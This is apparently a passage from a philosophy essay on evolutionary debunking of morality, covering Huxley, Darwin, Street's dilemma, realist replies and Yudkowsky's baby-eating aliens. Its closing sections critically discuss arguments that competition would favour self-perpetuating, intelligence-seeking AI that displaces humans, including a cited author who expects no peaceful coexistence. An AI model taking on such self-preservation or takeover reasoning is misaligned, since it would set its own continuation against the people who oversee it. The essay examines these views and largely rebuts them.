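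One objection is that the cosmic process produced the gardener too. The philosopher John Dewey argued in 1898 that a gardener doesn't fight nature as a whole but uses one part of it to change another. Huxley knew that the line was hard to draw. In *Evolution and Ethics and Other Essays*, he describes a beehive as a product of the cosmic process that is also a work of bee art, just as a garden is a work of human art. Every bee works for the good of the whole, but he adds that each "has its duty and none has any rights", so he didn't think a cooperative society was necessarily one to copy.

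Dewey's objection corrects Huxley's picture of two opposing forces, but it doesn't affect his main claim. Huxley said that the thief and the murderer follow nature as much as the philanthropist does. If evolution produced all three, their origin gives us no reason to admire one over the others.

The biologist George Williams, a critic of group selection, thought Huxley had judged nature too mildly. In a 1988 *Zygon* article, he accepted that "indifferent" might describe the physical universe but wanted a harsher word for living things, because selection shapes them to gain at each other's expense. He reversed the idea that we should follow nature, writing that "what is, in the biological world, normally ought not".

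Williams's list of horrors is a good answer to anyone who thinks nature is a moral guide, but his slogan has two problems. First, it depends on a moral premise as much as Spencer's view did, since we can't learn from selection that suffering is bad. Second, he counted help to relatives as selfish because it spreads the helper's genes, but selfishness in that sense is no criticism of a mother bear who risks her life for her cubs.

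### A duty to kill one's brothers

Mill, Huxley and Williams all judged nature by human moral standards. But if selection also shaped those standards, it is less clear why we should trust them.

Darwin thought that any social animal as intelligent as a human would develop some sense of right and wrong, but not necessarily ours. In *Descent of Man* (1871), he imagined people raised under exactly the same conditions as hive-bees. Unmarried women would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering.

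Many of Darwin's contemporaries accepted that humans had inherited their bodies from animals, but not that they had inherited their consciences the same way. According to the Darwin Correspondence Project, The Times condemned his theory for undermining the foundations of society, and the religious writer Frances Power Cobbe rebuked him for making the brutality of bees moral. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick suggested that a superior bee would surely look for a milder way to control the population. Darwin doubted this and pointed out that many human societies had killed baby girls.

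Cobbe's complaint blurs the distinction between believing that something is a duty and its being one. Darwin said only that the bee-people would believe it their duty to kill their brothers. But they would be as sincere as we are, and would find our horror as odd as we find their duty. If our consciences have the same kind of origin as theirs, we need a reason to think ours are more accurate.

### Street's dilemma

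The philosopher Sharon Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, turned this worry into an argument against **moral realism**. On her definition, a realist about value thinks that some things are good or bad whatever anyone's attitudes are, including the attitudes people would have after careful reflection. Her argument runs:

1. Selection has had an enormous influence on what humans value.
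2. Realists must say either that this influence had nothing to do with the independent truths about value, or that it did.
3. If it had nothing to do with them, most of our values are probably wrong.
4. If it did, selection must have favoured our ancestors because they could detect those truths, which is a bad scientific explanation.
5. So realism can't account for where our values came from.

To support the first premise, Street points out that people in almost every culture believe that survival is worth pursuing, that we owe more to our own children than to strangers, and that someone who helps us deserves help in return. A creature that believed the opposite would endanger itself and attack its young, so it would leave few descendants. Chimpanzees seem to have simple versions of the same tendencies, since they groom and share food with those who have helped them.

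Street thinks that our ancestors inherited unreflective tendencies, such as feeling that a threat to one's child calls for action, rather than moral beliefs themselves. These tendencies later shaped the beliefs that people hold and argue about. If we had evolved like lions, males would often have felt that the situation called for killing another male's young, and the mothers wouldn't have held it against them. Our considered morality would then probably have been different too.

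Premise 3 depends on how many possible values there are. Street compares a realist who denies any connection to someone who sets out for Bermuda and lets the wind and tides steer. The boat might arrive, but only by luck. The obvious response is that we can steer by thinking about our values and rejecting some of them. Street replies that we can judge a value only by relying on other values. If selection distorted nearly all of them, we would be correcting bad values with other bad values.

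Premise 4 is about rival explanations. On what Street calls the **tracking account**, our ancestors came to believe that they should look after their children because it was true, and because noticing such truths helped them to reproduce. On her **adaptive link account**, the belief spread because people who held it looked after their children. She thinks the second explanation is better in three ways:

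- It is simpler, because it doesn't need independent moral truths.
- It is clearer. A creature that fails to notice a predator gets eaten, but nobody has explained how failing to notice a moral truth would hurt it.
- It explains more, including beliefs that many of us now reject. People tend to think that outsiders deserve worse treatment, and this may have spread because it directed help towards relatives and likely partners. The tracking account can't say that it spread because it was true.

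The comparison with predators also shows why evolution doesn't undermine all our beliefs in the same way. Noticing lions was useful because there were lions to avoid, so an evolutionary explanation of our beliefs about lions has to assume that lions existed.

### How realists reply

A few realists defend the tracking account. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to it are flawed. Most realists accept that selection didn't favour our ancestors for noticing moral truths, and look for another explanation for why our beliefs might match those truths.

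In 2010, David Enoch proposed an explanation of how selection could lead creatures to true moral beliefs. He assumes that survival is at least somewhat good. Selection favours creatures that pursue survival, and such creatures will tend to believe that it is good. If he is right, their belief is true, although its truth is not why they hold it. They can then reason from it to other moral truths.

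Critics say that Enoch assumes what he needs to prove, because the belief that survival is good is one of the beliefs in doubt. He can answer that we can't check any basic ability without relying on it. For example, we use our eyes to test our eyesight. That is a fair answer to someone who demands a proof that assumes nothing. But the bee-people could make the same argument. They could assume that a brother's death is good because it is good for the hive, and then explain why selection led them to believe it. Enoch's reply shows that realism is compatible with evolution, but it doesn't show that our values are truer than theirs.

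Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that realists have a tenable position whether or not pain is usually bad. If it is, it is no surprise that creatures who evolved to dislike pain believe so. If it is not, our values are badly wrong, and a realist should say so. The dilemma would then add nothing to the doubts realists already had. This seems right as far as it goes, but it does not settle whether pain is usually bad.

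Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer gave a bolder reply in 2012. They accept that evolution undermines many moral beliefs, including the belief that we owe more to our own children than to strangers. But they think it can't explain the principle that one person's good matters as much as anyone else's. Someone who acted on that principle would help strangers even when this left her own family worse off, so selection should have worked against it. They conclude that we know the principle through reason, which spread because it was useful for other things and also lets us do advanced mathematics that never helped anyone survive.

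This reply matters for the argument from cruelty because, if it is right, an intelligent mind that selection gave no sympathy might still see that others' suffering counts, though it might not care. But the principle is only that everyone's good counts equally, and it doesn't specify what anyone's good consists of. To conclude that we should help people in pain, we also need the belief that pain is bad, which is the sort of belief selection would have given us anyway. Selection might explain impartiality too, if people started with sympathy for relatives and then tried to be consistent.

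Another common response is that Street's argument proves too much. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street’s Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) describes the worry that it would equally undermine realism about reasons for belief. Saying that what we have reason to *believe* depends on our attitudes is much stranger than saying this about what we have reason to *do*. Street doesn't regard this as a refutation, because she thinks, as she says in a note, that the dilemma does extend to reasons for belief.

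### Values without independent truths

Street's answer is **antirealism**, the view that truths about value depend on the attitudes of creatures that value things. On the version she uses as an example, something is valuable for a person if that person would still value it after testing all their values against each other and the facts. It is then no coincidence that breaking a bone is bad and that selection made us think so, because its badness depends on an attitude that selection gave us and that survives this test.

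People can still be wrong on this view. A man who thinks that outsiders deserve worse treatment is mistaken if he would drop the idea after thinking it through. But he can't be wrong by a standard independent of all his attitudes. Street says that nothing was valuable before life began, and that creatures then started to value things because those that valued certain things tended to survive. She isn't saying that whatever spreads is good, since a tendency can spread for a million years and the people who have it can still reject it when they think about it.

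Pain looks like the hardest case for Street, because it seems bad whatever anyone thinks. She asks what makes a sensation painful. If a patient with a broken leg takes a drug that makes him enjoy the sensation, he still has reasons to let the leg heal, but it is hard to believe that the sensation itself remains bad for him. If we say that it is no longer pain, because pain is a sensation that the creature having it dislikes, then pain's badness depends on an attitude after all. She thinks many animals, such as grizzly bears, have such attitudes.

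Realists can reply that pain is bad whatever anyone believes about it, and that the sufferer's dislike is part of the pain. The two sides would then largely agree about whether a cub's pain is bad for the cub, but still disagree about whether it gives an attacker a reason to stop. Realists can hold that it does, whatever the attacker wants, while antirealists of Street's kind think that depends on what the attacker would value after reflection. On this view, a mind that wanted harm, had its facts right and held no conflicting values might have no reason to stop, although its victims would have every reason to resist.

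### Aliens that eat their children

Yudkowsky's 2009 novella *Three Worlds Collide* imagines a species in roughly this position. He says he wrote it partly to illustrate points about naturalistic metaethics. In the first chapter, *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, a human crew meets crystalline creatures whose word for "good" literally means "to eat children". The children have full-sized brains, can talk, and scream as their parents eat them.

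The ship's psychologist works out how this could have evolved. The aliens' ancestors laid hundreds of eggs. When they took up farming, each tribe kept its young in a shared pen but couldn't feed them all. A parent who added fewer children to the pen would have left fewer survivors, so nobody held back. But more young survived in total if the adults ate most of them early and fed the rest well. Tribes therefore punished any parent who hid a child or spared its own. The emotions behind this punishment later became the basis for honour, friendship and loyalty. The aliens now write "mercy" and "wrong" with the same symbol.

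Once they had the technology, they could have altered themselves to have only one child each, which would have left no surplus children to eat. They chose not to, because by then they saw the sacrifice as the central truth of life. When a crew member wonders whether they could be persuaded that they are wrong, another gently says he doesn't think it works like that.

The story's biology is questionable. Parents who kept their young in separate pens would not have needed a communal slaughter, and growing a hundred large brains is wasteful when ninety-nine will be eaten. But a coherent story is enough to show that reflection needn't remove an evolved taste for doing harm, even if it can't show how often this would happen.

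The aliens improve by reflection in some ways. They used to kill everybody who disagreed with them, until they realised that a person can make a reasonable mistake from too little evidence. They then fought one last war, in which those who accepted science killed everyone who didn't. Their values could change further, because some of them rest on a factual mistake. In their fiction, wise aliens explain that no species can become intelligent and cooperative without eating its babies. Humans are a counterexample, so any alien who defended the practice as necessary for peace would have to reconsider, though one who thought it was good in itself would not.

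The Babyeaters in "Three Worlds Collide" aren't cruel in the narrow sense, because they love their children and want the sacrifice rather than the suffering it causes. Later in the story, a third species proposes, in effect, that they go on eating young that can't yet feel anything. Whether they could accept this would show how much of what they value depends on the harm. A species that insisted on conscious victims would be much better evidence that real cruelty can survive reflection.

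Philosophers disagree about whether aliens that evolved to approve of eating children would be mistaken. A realist can say that they would be, however carefully they had thought about it. Yudkowsky holds that our word "good" refers to things like happiness, freedom and fairness, and the aliens' word refers to something else, so they aren't disagreeing with us about what is good. Street counts a view of this type as antirealist, because no standard outside both groups decides whose word is better. None of these views implies that eating children is good because selection produced a species that approves of it.

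### Whether the values that win are good

Some writers think survival is the only real source of values. Jamie Freestone, for example, argues that everything living things seem to want derives from self-perpetuation. One of his examples is a bacterium that lives in the light organ of the Hawaiian bobtail squid. Each bacterium releases a signalling protein and starts to glow when the protein builds up, which happens when many of them are crowded together inside the squid. The light hides the squid from predators below, and the squid feeds the bacteria. He says it would be backwards to treat survival as a by-product of glowing, and that, for the same reason, a machine that wanted paperclips would have to put its own survival first or it would never make any.

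Freestone admits that it is a tautology that things which fail to perpetuate themselves disappear. This doesn't show that survival is the only goal. A novelist has to breathe to write, but her novels aren't a means to breathing. Freestone also urges people not to build an AI more powerful than humans, because he thinks it would obviously kill us. Such a machine might be better at perpetuating itself than we are, so he evidently doesn't think that this would make it a better thing to have in the world.

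The philosopher Nick Land thinks selection turns goals such as self-preservation and gaining resources from means into ends. He considers intelligence the highest of these ends because it improves all the others. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April 2026, defends a version of this view. The title refers to the **orthogonality thesis**, Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal.

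The essay accepts that a brilliant machine devoted to paperclips is possible, but argues that competition would not produce one. To keep its goal, the machine would have to keep translating "paperclip" into new terms as its understanding of physics changed, and refuse changes to itself that would make it more competitive. A rival that wanted intelligence for its own sake would not have to do either. The essay allows that one machine might defeat all its rivals and then keep a stupid goal, but argues that staying in control of everything would still require constant thought.

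The essay's argument is weakest where it moves from using intelligence to wanting it for its own sake. A machine that wants paperclips can also study physics and improve itself, and the essay doesn't estimate how much of a disadvantage it is to have to translate its goal into those activities. If the disadvantage is tiny, it may make little difference before the competition is over.

A commenter objected that ants are enormously successful without being clever. If small programs can copy themselves using almost no resources and take useful parts from each other, selection might favour vast numbers of simple, fast-changing ones. The essay's author answered that ants aren't competing with us to control the universe, and that we could change their environment faster than they could adapt. This narrows the claim from what selection favours in general to who would win one particular contest. Another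 commenter said that the conclusion has no implications for making AI safe, and a third said that an AI able to reflect on itself might well value itself above us. The author agreed with the third commenter and doesn't expect peaceful coexistence.

The essay lists five findings that would count against its view, such as intelligence-seeking agents regularly losing to agents with narrow goals. These are sensible tests of which goals last, but none would show whether a universe full of intelligence-seeking machines was good. The essay suggests that it might be, because it could contain understanding, agency and beauty without any humans. Many people would agree that those things are valuable, but that judgement doesn't depend on which agents win. If agents with narrow goals won, the author would presumably still think beauty was valuable.

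Human history has small examples of the same difference. The Shakers, a Christian sect that believed in pacifism, equality between men and women, and celibacy, had several thousand members in the United States in the 19th century and now have only a handful. Celibacy made it harder for the sect to last, but its decline is not evidence against pacifism or equality, just as growth would not have been evidence for them.

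*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) considers what could happen if selection were left to shape a society of digital minds that can copy themselves. Some spend part of their time on music, jokes, love and conversation, while others do only what helps them earn and multiply. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the two kinds start out equally common, and in each round of copying the minds that only work double in number, while the others grow by a factor of 1.9 because they take time off. After 100 rounds, only about 0.6% of the population would still enjoy such things. In another of Bostrom's scenarios, minds hand over more and more of their thinking to efficient specialised programs, until a highly productive economy contains nobody who is conscious.

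Nothing in either future has to want harm. The minds in the second would be the fittest, but they wouldn't want anything in the sense that matters to most of us. Bostrom concluded that only global coordination could reliably prevent such an outcome, for example by taxing or restricting the minds that would otherwise take over. He proposed that people decide what is worth keeping and change the selection pressures to protect it, much as Huxley's gardener does.

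The best objection to Bostrom's prediction is that minds with other values can be patient. Carl Shulman, who writes about AI and the long-term future, argued in 2012 that a civilisation that cares about happiness could spread through space almost as fast as one that cares only about spreading, by expanding first and spending its resources on happiness later. This works only if the competition eventually ends and the minds still care about happiness after working for so long.
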